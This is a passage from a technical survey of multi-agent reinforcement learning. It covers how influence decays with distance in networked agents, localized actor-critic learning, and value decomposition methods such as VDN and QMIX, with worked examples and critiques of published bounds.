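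The networked model keeps the transition formula of a factored MDP, but it does not assume a planner who knows the probabilities, and its agents do not need to communicate at every step, as agents with a coordination graph do. The drawback is that a localized policy cannot use evidence from an agent's history unless the state records it. Unlike a rover's history, a wireless user's history contains evidence about the other agents, because repeated failures suggest that a neighbour is using the same access point.

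### Why distant agents matter less

As in the ring of computers, an agent's value depends on more distant agents with every further step, but discounting limits their effect. Fix the agents' policies, and let $Q_i(s,a)$ be agent $i$'s expected discounted reward if the agents start in joint state $s$ with joint action $a$. Now change the states and actions of agents more than $\kappa$ hops away. The change travels at most one hop per step, so it cannot reach agent $i$ before step $\kappa+1$. If rewards lie between 0 and $\bar r$, then $Q_i$ changes by at most

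$$\sum_{t=\kappa+1}^{\infty} \gamma^t \bar r = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{\kappa+1}.$$

This property, called value locality, means that a change at one agent only slightly affects the long-run value at distant agents. It holds for every choice of localized policies and requires no assumption about how strongly neighbours affect each other. If rewards also depend on neighbours, the change arrives one step sooner.

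The bound can be weak when $\gamma$ is close to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes about 458 hops to fall to 1 percent of the largest possible value. The actual influence falls faster, as $(\gamma\mu)^{\kappa}$, if the distribution of each agent's state and action approaches its long-run distribution at a rate $\mu^t$.

### Learning from a neighbourhood

Because distant agents have little effect on $Q_i$, agent $i$ can replace it with a table $\hat Q_i$ indexed only by the states and actions of agents within $\kappa$ hops. On a line of agents with two states and two actions each, a table for $\kappa = 1$ has at most $4^3 = 64$ entries, however long the line is.

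The scalable actor-critic algorithm of Qu and colleagues alternates between two tasks. The critic estimates the value of the current policies, and the actor then improves the policies. While the agents act, the critic of agent $i$ updates its table after each step:

$$\hat Q_i(z) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\hat Q_i(z) + \alpha\,\big[r_i + \gamma\,\hat Q_i(z')\big].$$

Here $z$ contains the states and actions within $\kappa$ hops, $z'$ contains those at the next step, and $\alpha$ is a step size. This is the standard temporal-difference update, applied as if the neighbourhood were the whole system.

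The actor then adjusts the parameters $\theta_i$ of agent $i$'s policy $\zeta_i$ in the direction

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \Big[\frac1n \sum_{j \in N_i^\kappa} \hat Q_j\Big] \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \zeta_i(a_i \mid s_i),$$

where $N_i^\kappa$ is the set of agents within $\kappa$ hops. An action becomes more likely if high values for the whole neighbourhood tend to follow it. The sum can leave out agents farther away because agent $i$'s action barely affects them. Agents exchange information within their neighbourhoods during training and need no communication afterwards.

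Let $J$ be the team's expected discounted reward. After $M$ rounds, with high probability, a weighted average of the squared gradient norm $\|\nabla J\|^2$ over the rounds is at most

$$\text{a term of order } \frac{1}{\sqrt M} \text{, up to logarithms,} \;+\; \frac{12 L^2 c\,\bar r}{(1-\gamma)^5}\,\rho^{\kappa+1}.$$

Here $c$ and $\rho$ describe the decay, and $L$ bounds how sensitive the policies are to their parameters. If discounting is the only source of decay, $c = \bar r/(1-\gamma)$ and $\rho = \gamma$. The algorithm finds an approximate stationary point, where small changes to the policies hardly change the reward. Such a point need not be close to the optimum, as with the two operators with a joint reward who both leave their machines broken.

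The second term of the bound is also very loose. The same paper shows that $\|\nabla J\|$ is at most $\bar r L/(1-\gamma)^2$. If discounting is the only source of decay, the second term is smaller than the square of this limit only when $12\gamma^{\kappa+1} < (1-\gamma)^2$. That requires $\kappa \ge 13$ for $\gamma = 0.7$ and $\kappa \ge 67$ for $\gamma = 0.9$.

Training also has to visit every combination of states and actions in a neighbourhood often enough to estimate its value, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of agents in the neighbourhood. In a dense network one hop may reach every agent, and the method then saves nothing. In the epidemic example, nobody can become infected again once everyone is healthy, so the example meets the condition on visits only if some infection comes from outside.

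### What the experiments show

Qu and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a line of eight agents with $\gamma = 0.7$. Only agent 1 earns a reward, which it receives whenever its state is 1. Its next state is 1 only if agent 2's state is 1 now. Agents 2 to 7 can reach state 1 only by choosing action 1, which always works if the next agent is in state 1 and works with probability 0.8 otherwise. Agent 8 controls its own state completely. The best policy is for agents 2 to 8 always to choose action 1.

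Performance improved as $\kappa$ rose from 0, but only slightly beyond $\kappa = 1$. The gap to the optimum shrank roughly exponentially up to $\kappa = 4$ and then levelled off, partly because larger tables take longer to train. So one hop was nearly enough, although the theorem is uninformative here even for the whole line. But the problem is easy, since no agent has to adapt its action to its state.

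The other test used the wireless example, with 36 users on a six-by-six grid, packets that expire after two steps, and access points at the corners of each user's square. The learners did better than a version of ALOHA, a classic protocol in which users send at random, even though this version chose access points using success probabilities that the learners did not know. Learners with $\kappa = 1$ outperformed those with $\kappa = 0$, which learn independently, and $\kappa = 2$ brought a small further gain. The order was similar when the researchers placed the users in the squares at random.

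These results are good evidence that information about neighbours helps, but they do not test the theorem. A user in the middle of the grid has four possible states, five actions and eight neighbours, so a full table for $\kappa = 1$ would have $20^9$, or 512 billion, entries, too many for any training run to visit each one repeatedly.

### When there is no discounting

Engineers often judge a communication network by its long-run throughput, which is an average reward per step. Without a discount factor, an effect that arrives late counts as much as one that arrives early, so distance alone no longer makes an effect small. In their paper on average reward, Qu and colleagues show that some such problems encode NP-hard problems such as graph colouring. Value locality therefore cannot hold for all average-reward problems, and requires an assumption about how strongly the agents interact.

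Their assumption limits the total influence on each agent. Let $C_{ij}$ be the most that a change in agent $j$'s current state can shift the distribution of agent $i$'s next state, whatever the other agents' states and agent $i$'s action. The measure of the shift is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For $j = i$, the change can include agent $i$'s own action. The row-sum condition, or Dobrushin condition, is

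$$\sum_j C_{ij} \le \rho < 1 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

Suppose a change has shifted the distribution of every agent's state by at most $e$. One step later, the shift for agent $i$ is at most $\sum_j C_{ij}\,e \le \rho e$. A change from more than $\kappa$ hops away takes at least $\kappa+1$ steps to reach agent $i$, and by then it shifts the distribution of that agent's state by at most $\rho^{\kappa+1}$. Summing over that step and all later ones bounds the effect on agent $i$'s value by $\bar r\rho^{\kappa+1}/(1-\rho)$. With discounting as well, the decay rate per hop is $\gamma\rho$, which improves on the rate of $\gamma$ from discounting alone.

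Suppose that in an epidemic an infected person recovers with probability 0.5 per step, and each infected neighbour passes on the disease with probability at most 0.1. A person's own state can then change their chance of being infected at the next step by 0.5, and each neighbour's state can change it by up to 0.1. With four neighbours, the row sum is $0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9$, which meets the condition. With six, it is 1.1, which does not. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for influence to fade with distance, and influence also faded in most of the problems that Qu and colleagues generated at random.

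When influence fades in this way, a version of the actor-critic algorithm also works for average reward. The guarantee is again an approximate stationary point, with a gradient of order $\rho^{\kappa+1}$, but it holds only in the limit and gives no bound on training time.

### Separating the environment from the policy

The row-sum condition uses the worst possible actions, even if the agents' policies rarely choose them or hardly react to changes in state. Chakraborty and colleagues take the policy into account by using three matrices:

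- $E^{\mathrm s}_{ji}$ is the largest shift in agent $j$'s next state when agent $i$'s state changes and all actions stay fixed.
- $E^{\mathrm a}_{ji}$ is the largest shift in agent $j$'s next state when agent $i$'s action changes and all states stay fixed.
- $\Pi_{ki}$ is the largest shift in agent $k$'s choice of action when agent $i$'s state changes.

A change in agent $i$'s state can affect agent $j$ directly, or it can change some agent $k$'s action, which then affects agent $j$. The total influence in one step is therefore at most

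$$H_{ji} = E^{\mathrm s}_{ji} + \sum_k E^{\mathrm a}_{jk}\,\Pi_{ki}.$$

Influence over $t$ steps is at most $H^t$, the matrix multiplied by itself $t$ times. These powers shrink to zero exactly when the spectral radius of $H$, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. For a matrix without negative entries, the spectral radius is never larger than the largest row sum, so this condition is easier to meet. Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate the difference with two agents:

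$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^t = 0.6^t \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ t & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each agent's state affects its own next state, and agent 1 also affects agent 2, but not the reverse. The second row sums to 1.2, so the row-sum condition fails. Both eigenvalues are 0.6, so the spectral condition holds. The largest row sum of $H^t$ is 1.2 after one step, 1.08 after two, 0.86 after three and 0.07 after ten. Influence can build up at first, but it cannot circulate between the agents and eventually fades. If agent 2 also affected agent 1 with strength 0.6, the spectral radius would be 1.2 and the spectral condition would fail.

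The early build-up affects how many steps one has to count. Chakraborty and colleagues write that $\kappa = 10$ brings the truncation error below 0.01. This holds for $0.6^{11}$, which is about 0.004, but not for the full bound, which sums the influence from all the omitted steps. If each agent's state can change the reward by 1, this sum is about 0.12 at $\kappa = 10$ and falls below 0.01 only at $\kappa = 16$.

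Suppose each agent in a longer chain affects itself and the next agent with strength 0.6. The spectral radius is still 0.6, but adding up all the powers of $H$ bounds the effect on an agent $d$ hops downstream by $2.5 \times 1.5^d$ times that agent's largest change in reward. This bound grows with distance and reaches about 144 times that change at ten hops. The true effect may be much smaller, but a spectral radius below 1 does not by itself show that distant agents in a large network are negligible. The row-sum condition is harder to meet, but its bound does not grow with the number of agents.

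### Smoother policies

The environment fixes $E^{\mathrm s}$ and $E^{\mathrm a}$, but the agents can reduce $\Pi$ by reacting less sharply to changes in state. A softmax policy gives each action a score and chooses it with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\tau}$. As the temperature $\tau$ rises, the policy goes from almost always choosing the action with the highest score to choosing almost at random. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that $\Pi_{ki} \le L_{ki}/(2\tau)$, where $L_{ki}$ is the most that a change in agent $i$'s state can change any of agent $k$'s scores. A higher temperature therefore lowers the bound on the spectral radius.

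To see the drawback, suppose each of two agents has state 0 or 1 and earns 1 for choosing the action that matches its state. Each agent's next state is the other's last action. If both always choose the matching action, they swap states forever, so the effect of changing either state never fades. Now suppose both use softmax policies with a score of 1 for the matching action and 0 for the other.

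| Temperature | Average reward per agent | Spectral radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.24 |

At a temperature of 1, less than half of the influence remains after each step, but the agents lose 27 percent of the reward. In general, the loss is at most of order $\tau\log|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of joint actions. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest starting at a temperature high enough for the spectral condition to hold, then lowering it in stages while increasing $\kappa$.

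The required temperature can grow with the network. In another of their examples, a hub observes all the other agents, whose next states copy the hub's action. With 20 other agents, each able to change the hub's scores by up to 1, their bound guarantees locality only for temperatures above 10. At a temperature of 10, a hub with two actions scored 1 and 0 would choose the better one only about 52 percent of the time. Smoothing also cannot help when agents' states affect each other regardless of their actions. If two agents' next states copy each other's current states, the spectral radius is 1 under every policy.

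### What the 2026 guarantee assumes

Chakraborty and colleagues also use locality to improve policies, one agent at a time. In the average-reward setting, a bias function $h$ takes the place of the value function. It measures how much more total reward the agents can expect from a given joint state than from a typical one. The method approximates $h$ by adding up expected rewards for the first $\kappa$ steps and the present one, and then makes actions with a higher estimated benefit more likely. The change in average reward is at least

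$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}] - \frac{2nC}{1-\lambda}\,\lambda^{\kappa+1}\,b.$$

The KL divergence measures how far the agent's new policy is from the old one, and $\eta$ controls the size of the update. The influence after $t$ steps is at most $C\lambda^t$, for constants $C$ and $\lambda < 1$, and $b$ is the largest effect that a change in one agent's state can have on the expected reward. An update can therefore reduce the average reward by no more than the second term, which shrinks as $\kappa$ grows.

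The guarantee assumes that an oracle supplies the approximation of $h$ and the estimated benefit of each action. In the general model, these depend on every agent's reward and on averages over all the other agents' actions, so an agent cannot compute them from its neighbourhood. It can compute the bound on influence locally by exchanging messages for $\kappa$ rounds, provided the matrix entries are known. The paper leaves open how to estimate the other two quantities from local data. One option is to restrict what each agent observes, and another is to learn an approximation that depends only on nearby agents, as the critic of Qu and colleagues does.

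### Links that change and policies that depend on each other

So far the graph has been fixed. In a real wireless network, a transmission can interfere with users beyond its normal range, and users move. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Networked Systems*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2020) let a random set of links determine who affects whom at each step. Some links may join distant agents, and each agent can observe others within a fixed number of hops.

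The influence of distant agents now depends on how soon a chain of links can reach agent $i$. If this takes $X$ steps from outside the $\kappa$-hop neighbourhood, the effect on $Q_i$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^X]/(1-\gamma)$. If influence can cross at most $m$ hops per step, each hop multiplies it by about $\gamma^{1/m}$ instead of $\gamma$. With $m = 3$, a neighbourhood has to extend about three times as far for the same accuracy.

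Links can be any length if long ones are rare enough. If the probability of a link falls exponentially with distance and the number of agents at each distance grows only polynomially, influence falls almost exponentially, as $\rho^{\kappa/(1+\ln(\kappa+1))}$ for some $\rho < 1$. In "small-world" models of social networks, long links are more common, and influence falls no faster than a power of the distance. For discounted rewards, essentially the same actor-critic algorithm finds an approximate stationary point, but $\kappa$ must be larger when influence spreads faster. The analysis requires the links at each step to be independent of earlier ones, which is unrealistic for users who move gradually.

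An agent's policy can also depend on its neighbours' policies. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Scalable Coupled Policy Algorithm for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, let each agent's action probabilities depend on its own state and on the policy parameters of agents within $\kappa_p$ hops. Their model again assumes transition independence, so agents affect each other only through their neighbours' rewards and policy parameters. In their example, each transmitter sets its power, and its neighbours' power reduces its reward through interference but does not affect its state.

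With independent transitions, an agent's Q-function depends only on the states and actions of the agent and its direct neighbours, so there is no truncation error. Instead of storing a table, the algorithm estimates a discounted sum from a single run that stops at a random time. The run reaches step $\tau$ with probability $\gamma^{\tau/2}$, and the algorithm multiplies the reward at that step by another $\gamma^{\tau/2}$, so on average the reward has the correct weight, $\gamma^\tau$.

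Dai and colleagues prove that the gradient converges to zero with probability 1, whereas the guarantees for coupled transitions leave an error that depends on $\kappa$. The limit is a stationary point, which may not be an optimum. In a simulated robot path-planning task, the algorithm outperformed the methods they compared it with. Each agent needs states, actions and rewards only from nearby agents, but it keeps an estimate of every agent's policy parameters, so its messages grow with the size of the whole network.

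## Learning in cooperative teams: when the team's value can be split

The agents on a network each earned their own reward, but in many cooperative tasks the team gets a single reward. One example is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of tests based on the video game StarCraft II, in which each agent controls one unit in a small battle and sees only its surroundings. On a map with eight enemies, a unit has 13 actions, so a team of eight has about 816 million joint actions.

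A common approach is to train the agents together but let them act separately. A central program can use the full state of the battle during training, but each agent chooses its actions using only its own history $\tau_i$ of observations and actions.

### A sum of individual values

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) introduced VDN, which writes the team's Q-function as a sum of functions for single agents:

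$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\tau,a) = \sum_i Q_i(\tau_i,a_i).$$

Each $Q_i$ is a neural network. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agents act, and the team receives a reward $r$.
2. The program computes a target $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{tot}}(\tau',a')$, where $\tau'$ contains the new histories.
3. It adjusts all the networks together to reduce $(y - Q_{\text{tot}}(\tau,a))^2$.

Each agent's action appears in only one term, so the maximum in the second step is easy to find and the agents can act separately after training. Training fits only the total of the individual values, so it doesn't require knowing how much each agent contributed to the reward. A single $Q_i$ is therefore not an estimate of any expected reward, as *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out.

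In the 2017 experiments, VDN outperformed a single learner that controlled the whole team, as well as agents that learned separately from the team reward. Like Koller and Parr's additive value functions, VDN assumes that the value is a sum of simpler functions, even though the transitions and rewards may not have the structure that would make this sum exact.

### A monotone mixture

*QMIX* (2018) replaces the sum with a more flexible function:

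$$Q_{\text{tot}} = f(Q_1,\dots,Q_n;\, s), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0.$$

Here $f$ is a second neural network, which can combine the individual values differently in each state $s$. Its weights on the individual values are never negative, so raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. The agents' individually best actions therefore form a best joint action. *QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) calls this property individual-global-max, or IGM.

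A game with two steps shows what the extra flexibility can achieve. At the first step, agent 1 chooses which of two games the team will play. The first game always pays 7. The second pays 8 if both agents choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. These are the values that each method learned for the second game:

| | Neither chooses B | One chooses B | Both choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True payoff | 0 | 1 | 8 |
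| VDN | −1.87 | about 2.3 | 6.51 |
| QMIX | 0.00 | 1.00 | 8.00 |

VDN underestimates the best outcome of the second game, so agent 1 chooses the first game and the team earns 7 instead of the 8 it earns with QMIX.

### A payoff table that defeats both

Son and colleagues tested both methods on a single-step game. The rows are agent 1's actions and the columns are agent 2's.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
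| A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Action A works only if both agents choose it, like two hunters attacking a dangerous animal. No sum can represent this table, because $8 + 0$ does not equal $-12 - 12$.

A monotone mixture cannot represent it either. If agent 2 chooses B, agent 1 does better with B than with A, so $Q_1(B)$ must be higher than $Q_1(A)$. But if agent 2 chooses A, agent 1 does better with A, which requires the opposite order.

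After 20,000 steps of random exploration, the methods had learned these values:

| | Both choose A | One chooses A | Neither chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True payoff | 8 | −12 | 0 |
| VDN | −5.42 | −4.70 to −3.87 | −3.63 to −3.02 |
| QMIX | −8.08 | −8.08 | 0.01 to 0.03 |

With both methods, the agents avoid A and earn 0. QMIX gives nearly the same value to all five outcomes that involve A, whose true average is −8. It fails partly because of how it was trained. A monotone mixture that assigned 8 to (A, A) and −6 to everything else would have a lower total squared error, 288 instead of 320, and would lead the agents to choose (A, A).

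Son and colleagues' own method, QTRAN, learns an unrestricted joint value as well as individual values. The sum of the individual values has to match the joint value at the best joint action, but elsewhere it only has to be at least as high. QTRAN correctly estimated the payoff of (A, A) at 8.00. Its sum for (A, B) was 6.13, far above the true −12, but the agents still chose (A, A) because 6.13 is below 8.

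### Learned pairwise terms

With two agents, a pairwise term is the whole table, so it can represent the table exactly. Pairwise terms save space in larger teams. Eight agents with six actions each have about 1.7 million joint actions, but only 28 pairs with 36 joint actions each, so the pairwise tables hold 1,008 numbers in total.

Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2019), in *Deep Coordination Graphs*, learn such terms with neural networks:

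$$Q(\tau,a) = \frac1n \sum_i f(a_i \mid \tau_i) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal E|} \sum_{\{i,j\} \in \mathcal E} g(a_i,a_j \mid \tau_i,\tau_j),$$

where $\mathcal E$ is the set of linked pairs. All the pairs share one network for $g$, so the experience of one pair helps to train the others. The agents choose a joint action with max-plus, the message-passing method for coordination graphs. They therefore have to communicate while acting, which VDN and QMIX avoid.

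The main test had eight agents hunting eight prey on a grid. Two agents that attacked the same prey together earned 10, and an agent that attacked alone incurred a penalty. Suppose the penalty is 2 and a neighbouring hunter chooses at random from six actions. An attack then earns $\tfrac16 \times 10 - \tfrac56 \times 2 = 0$ on average, so early in training it looks no better than doing nothing. Böhmer and colleagues call this problem relative overgeneralization, in which an action that is good with a cooperating partner looks bad because partners still act randomly.

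At this penalty, VDN and QMIX earned no reward, while a deep coordination graph that linked every pair of agents came close to the optimum in every run. When the graph had fewer links, arranged in a line, ring or star, some runs succeeded and others failed completely. QTRAN also learned the task but needed more experience.

Pairwise terms made little difference on six StarCraft maps. The deep coordination graph performed about as well as VDN on almost all of them, and a version that used the full state during training matched QMIX. Böhmer and colleagues conclude that the StarCraft tests probably do not involve relative overgeneralization. The early StarCraft scores are therefore weak evidence about how VDN and QMIX perform when agents have to take a risk together.

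*PairVDN* (Buzzard, 2025) also uses pairwise terms but finds the best joint action by dynamic programming. It outperformed VDN and QMIX on Box Jump, a new task with many agents.

Pairwise terms cannot represent every Q-function either. *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs* (2022) proves this with a four-agent game whose reward depends on how many agents choose action B. To see how this can happen, suppose the team earns 1 if all four choose B and 0 otherwise. For interchangeable agents, a sum of individual and pairwise terms is a quadratic function of the number who choose B, and no quadratic equals 0 at 0, 1, 2 and 3 but 1 at 4.

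### When a sum is exact

For a fixed policy, three conditions together make a sum exact:

- each component has separate transitions;
- the reward is additive;
- each component's action depends only on its own state.

Each component then evolves independently of the others, so its expected reward at any later step depends only on its own starting state and action. The team's Q-function is therefore the sum of the components' Q-functions.

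A linking constraint usually breaks the third condition. In the earlier example of two machines and one technician, suppose there is only one decision and the technician always repairs machine 1 first. When machine 2 is down, machine 2 is worth 1 if machine 1 is working and 0 if machine 1 is also down, so its value depends on machine 1's state.

Coupled transitions violate the first condition. If one StarCraft unit draws enemy fire away from another, the second unit's chance of survival depends on the first unit's state.

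A joint reward violates the second condition. Suppose an enemy has one hit point left, either of two units can shoot it, and the team earns 1 for the kill. The team's reward is 1 if one or both units shoot and 0 if neither does. The additivity check fails because $1 + 0 \neq 1 + 1$.

An inexact sum can still lead to good decisions. If the units explore at random, the best-fitting sum for the last example gives 0.25 when neither shoots, 0.75 when one does and 1.25 when both do. All four values are wrong by the same amount, but both units still correctly learn to shoot.

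### Fitting a sum that is not exact

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derived what VDN learns when no exact sum exists. They assume that the agents chose independently in the training data and sometimes tried every action. If each agent sees the full state, one round of fitting gives

$$Q_i(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\big[y(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big] - \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_a\big[y(s,a)\big],$$

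apart from constants that cancel in the sum. The first term is the average target when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ and the others, whose actions are $a_{-i}$, act as they did in the data. The second is a baseline that does not affect agent $i$'s choice.

In the three-by-three table, let $p$ be the probability that the partner chose A in the data. The average payoff is $20p - 12$ for A and $-12p$ for B or C, so A looks better only if $p$ is above 0.375. Random exploration gives $p = 1/3$, just below this threshold.

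The result therefore depends on how the agents collected the data. Wang and colleagues prove that if the data come from the agents' current policies with little random exploration, at least one stable set of values leads to an optimal policy. But this guarantee is only local. In the table, two agents who usually choose the same action will keep choosing it, even if that action is B.

With fixed data from random actions, the values can even grow without limit. Suppose two agents have two actions each, and three of their four joint actions return them to the same state while the fourth ends the task. If the current estimate of the state's value is $V > 0$, the targets are $\gamma V$ three times and 0 once. The best-fitting sum has a maximum of $1.25\,\gamma V$, which becomes the new estimate. If $\gamma > 0.8$, this is larger than $V$, so the estimate grows every round. Wang and colleagues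 constructed a problem with two states that diverges for the same range of $\gamma$, and VDN diverged on it in practice.

They also prove that this cannot happen to a method that can represent every Q-function with the IGM property, provided each agent observes the full state and the data cover every joint action. QPLEX, another value decomposition method, can represent all of these functions. On nine StarCraft maps, using fixed data from an earlier VDN training run, QPLEX and QTRAN did well while VDN did poorly. The researchers added the full state to each agent's observations to match the theory.

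### Ties, and learning policies directly

Even the full IGM class has trouble when several joint actions are equally good. In *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) prove that no IGM method can represent a game in which two agents each choose action 1 or 2 and earn 1 if their choices differ and 0 otherwise. If agent 1 prefers action 1, the joint action (2, 1) cannot be optimal, although it also earns 1. If neither agent has a preference, all four joint actions have to be optimal, including the two that earn 0.

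This proof requires every optimal joint action to consist of individually best actions. The convergence theorem of Wang and colleagues can hold for this game only if it requires this of just one optimal joint action. One is also enough to act well, so a method may fail to represent the payoffs and still earn 1.

Agents can also learn their policies directly, with a central critic that estimates values during training. They never have to maximise the critic's estimate over joint actions, so the estimate does not need to be split. Fu and colleagues prove that this method can reach one of the two optima if each agent has its own policy. If both agents share one policy that chooses action 1 with probability $\alpha$, their expected reward is only $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is at most 0.5.

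Fu and colleagues also cite studies from 2020 and 2021 in which multi-agent PPO, a central-critic method, did surprisingly well against value decomposition on many cooperative tests. In their own experiments on StarCraft and a football simulation, giving each agent its own policy often improved multi-agent PPO further.

However, learning policies directly does not solve the three-by-three table. If both agents start by choosing actions at random, A has the lowest expected payoff, so following the gradient makes A less likely.

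Agents can also choose actions in sequence, each seeing the choices of those before it. Fu and colleagues do this with an attention-based network similar to those that generate text one word at a time. It can learn both optima of their game, but the agents have to broadcast their actions.

### Removing the monotonicity constraint

Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Monotonicity* that QMIX's monotonicity constraint may be unnecessary. Without it, an agent's individually best action need not be part of the best joint action, so the agents could learn the correct payoffs and still choose a poor joint action, as happened under random exploration. But when the agents mostly chose their individually best actions during training, the unconstrained version consistently found the optimal joint action in small matrix games. It also outperformed monotone methods on larger benchmarks.

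Hu and colleagues offer a proof for single-state games. They model training as smooth descent on the squared error, with each joint action weighted by how often the agents choose it. They conclude that if the values fit the payoffs perfectly but lead to the wrong joint action, training is at an unstable saddle point and will move away from it.

This conclusion cannot be right as stated. The loss is a weighted sum of squares, so it is never negative, and a perfect fit, where the loss is zero, must be a minimum. It cannot be the saddle point described in the proof, because the loss would then have to curve downwards in some direction. The experiments are still evidence that near-greedy exploration helps, but they need another explanation.

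### Markov entanglement

*Multi-agent Markov Entanglement* asks how far a sum is from exact for a given policy. Let $P^\pi$ contain the probability of each next joint state and action, given the current ones. Two agents, A and B, are separable if

$$P^\pi = \sum_j x_j\, P_A^{(j)} \otimes P_B^{(j)}, \qquad \sum_j x_j = 1,$$

and entangled otherwise. Each product $P_A^{(j)} \otimes P_B^{(j)}$ describes two agents that move independently, and the weights $x_j$ may be negative. In other words, the distribution of each agent's next state and action depends only on its own current state and action, although the two agents' next actions may be correlated.

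This condition allows some policies that respect a linking constraint. Suppose a technician tosses a coin at every step to decide which of two machines to visit. The machines' actions are perfectly correlated, because exactly one gets a visit, but each machine's chance of a visit is always one half. With separate transitions and additive rewards, the team's value is exactly the sum of the machines' values. But the policy is wasteful because when only one machine is down, the technician spends half the visits on the other.

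If the agents are separable, the team's value is a sum of parts, and each agent can learn its part from its own states, actions and rewards. Conversely, if such a sum is exact for every choice of local rewards, the agents must be separable. A sum fitted to the total reward, as in VDN, can be exact in some entangled systems because each agent's part may then depend on other agents' rewards.

When agents are entangled, the paper measures how far they are from being separable. For agent $i$, let $E_i$ be the error in the best prediction of its next state and action from its current ones alone, measured in total variation distance at the worst joint state and action. If agent $i$'s reward is at most $r_i^{\max}$ in size, the error of the sum is at most

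$$\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2} \sum_i E_i\, r_i^{\max}.$$

The bound can be very loose. In the example of the two machines without repairs, a working machine survives with probability 0.9 beside a working neighbour and 0.5 beside a broken one. The best single prediction is 0.7, so $E_i = 0.2$ for each machine. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 144, although the two machines can never earn more than 20 in total.

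A second version of the bound averages over the states the policy visits in the long run, instead of taking the worst state. It is especially useful for weakly coupled MDPs. Their transitions are already separate, so $E_i$ depends only on how well agent $i$'s own state predicts its action.

Under an index policy for a restless bandit, this prediction improves as the number of arms grows. Arms in high-priority states almost always get the action, and arms in low-priority states almost never do. An arm's chance of getting the action depends much on the other arms only if its state is near the priority level where the budget runs out, and in a large population that chance becomes nearly constant. The paper proves that $E_i$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt N$, assuming non-degeneracy and a global attractor, so the total error is at most of order $\sqrt N$. If the total value grows in proportion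 to $N$, the relative error is at most of order $1/\sqrt N$.

The paper tested this on a restless bandit with up to $N = 1{,}800$ identical arms. Each arm had four states, and the policy acted on a fifth of the arms at each step. Each arm learned its values from a run of $5N$ steps, or 9,000 for the largest system, which has more than $10^{1000}$ joint states. The relative error was at most 3 percent at every size tested, and the estimated entanglement fell at about the predicted rate.

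This is good evidence for the theory, but the test was easy. The discount factor was 0.5, so a reward ten steps away counted for about 0.1 percent of its size. The test also evaluated one fixed policy and did not check whether the learned values would help find a better one.

The same approach covers other couplings. A joint reward adds $e/(1-\gamma)$ to the averaged bound, where $e$ is the average error of the best additive approximation to the reward. In a factored MDP whose agents have local policies, $E_i$ depends only on agent $i$'s neighbours. This makes $E_i$ easier to compute, but not necessarily small.

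### How much structure learned teams use

VDN, QMIX and deep coordination graphs do not model the transitions, so they cannot exploit factored dynamics directly. Deep coordination graphs could use a sparse graph, but Böhmer and colleagues found that the fully connected one did best in all their experiments, and they recommend it when nothing is known about the task. Learning algorithms for factored MDPs, like that of Kearns and Koller, do use the transition structure, but they need a planner.

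*Locality Matters* (2021) states its assumptions more explicitly. It derives a truncated decomposition for teams with additive rewards in which agents' influence on one another decays exponentially with distance. The same decay lets networked agents learn from their neighbourhoods.

Some commercial systems have a structure close to a weakly coupled MDP. According to *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, the ride-hailing companies DiDi and Lyft estimate a value function for individual drivers and add these values when assigning orders. Total revenue is the sum of the drivers' revenues, and the main link between drivers is that only one can take each order. New orders affect all the drivers, but the theory covers shared signals like these if every driver's value function includes them.

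Testing a decomposition on real customers is expensive, and Lyft's experiment required a complex design that switched between policies over time. Estimating entanglement in a weakly coupled MDP requires only the policy and a simulated run. In a test with 900 arms, the estimate settled within 900 steps. A low estimate means that the sum is accurate on average over the states the policy visits, but the sum can still be accurate when the estimate is high.

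## How the models contain and translate into one another

The seven problems so far combine a small number of assumptions in different ways.

| Problem | A component's next state depends on | Reward | Actions | Allowed joint actions | Who observes what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One administrator for many computers | its own state, its neighbour's state and the global action | additive | one global action | any choice on the list | the administrator sees every machine |
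| An agent at each computer | its own state, its neighbour's state and its own action | additive | local | all | agents see the variables in their own terms and exchange messages |
| Tasks that share resources | its own state and action | additive | local | those within the budgets | the planner sees every task |
| Calls to mothers | its own state and action | additive | call or don't call | those within the weekly limit | the charity sees every mother's listening record |
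| Two rovers | its own state and action | local rewards plus a few joint terms | local | all | each rover sees only its own state |
| Wireless users, epidemics, traffic | its own state, its neighbours' states and its own action (sometimes also theirs) | additive | local | all | each agent sees only its own state |
| StarCraft teams | possibly every unit's state and action | one team reward | local | all | each unit sees its surroundings |

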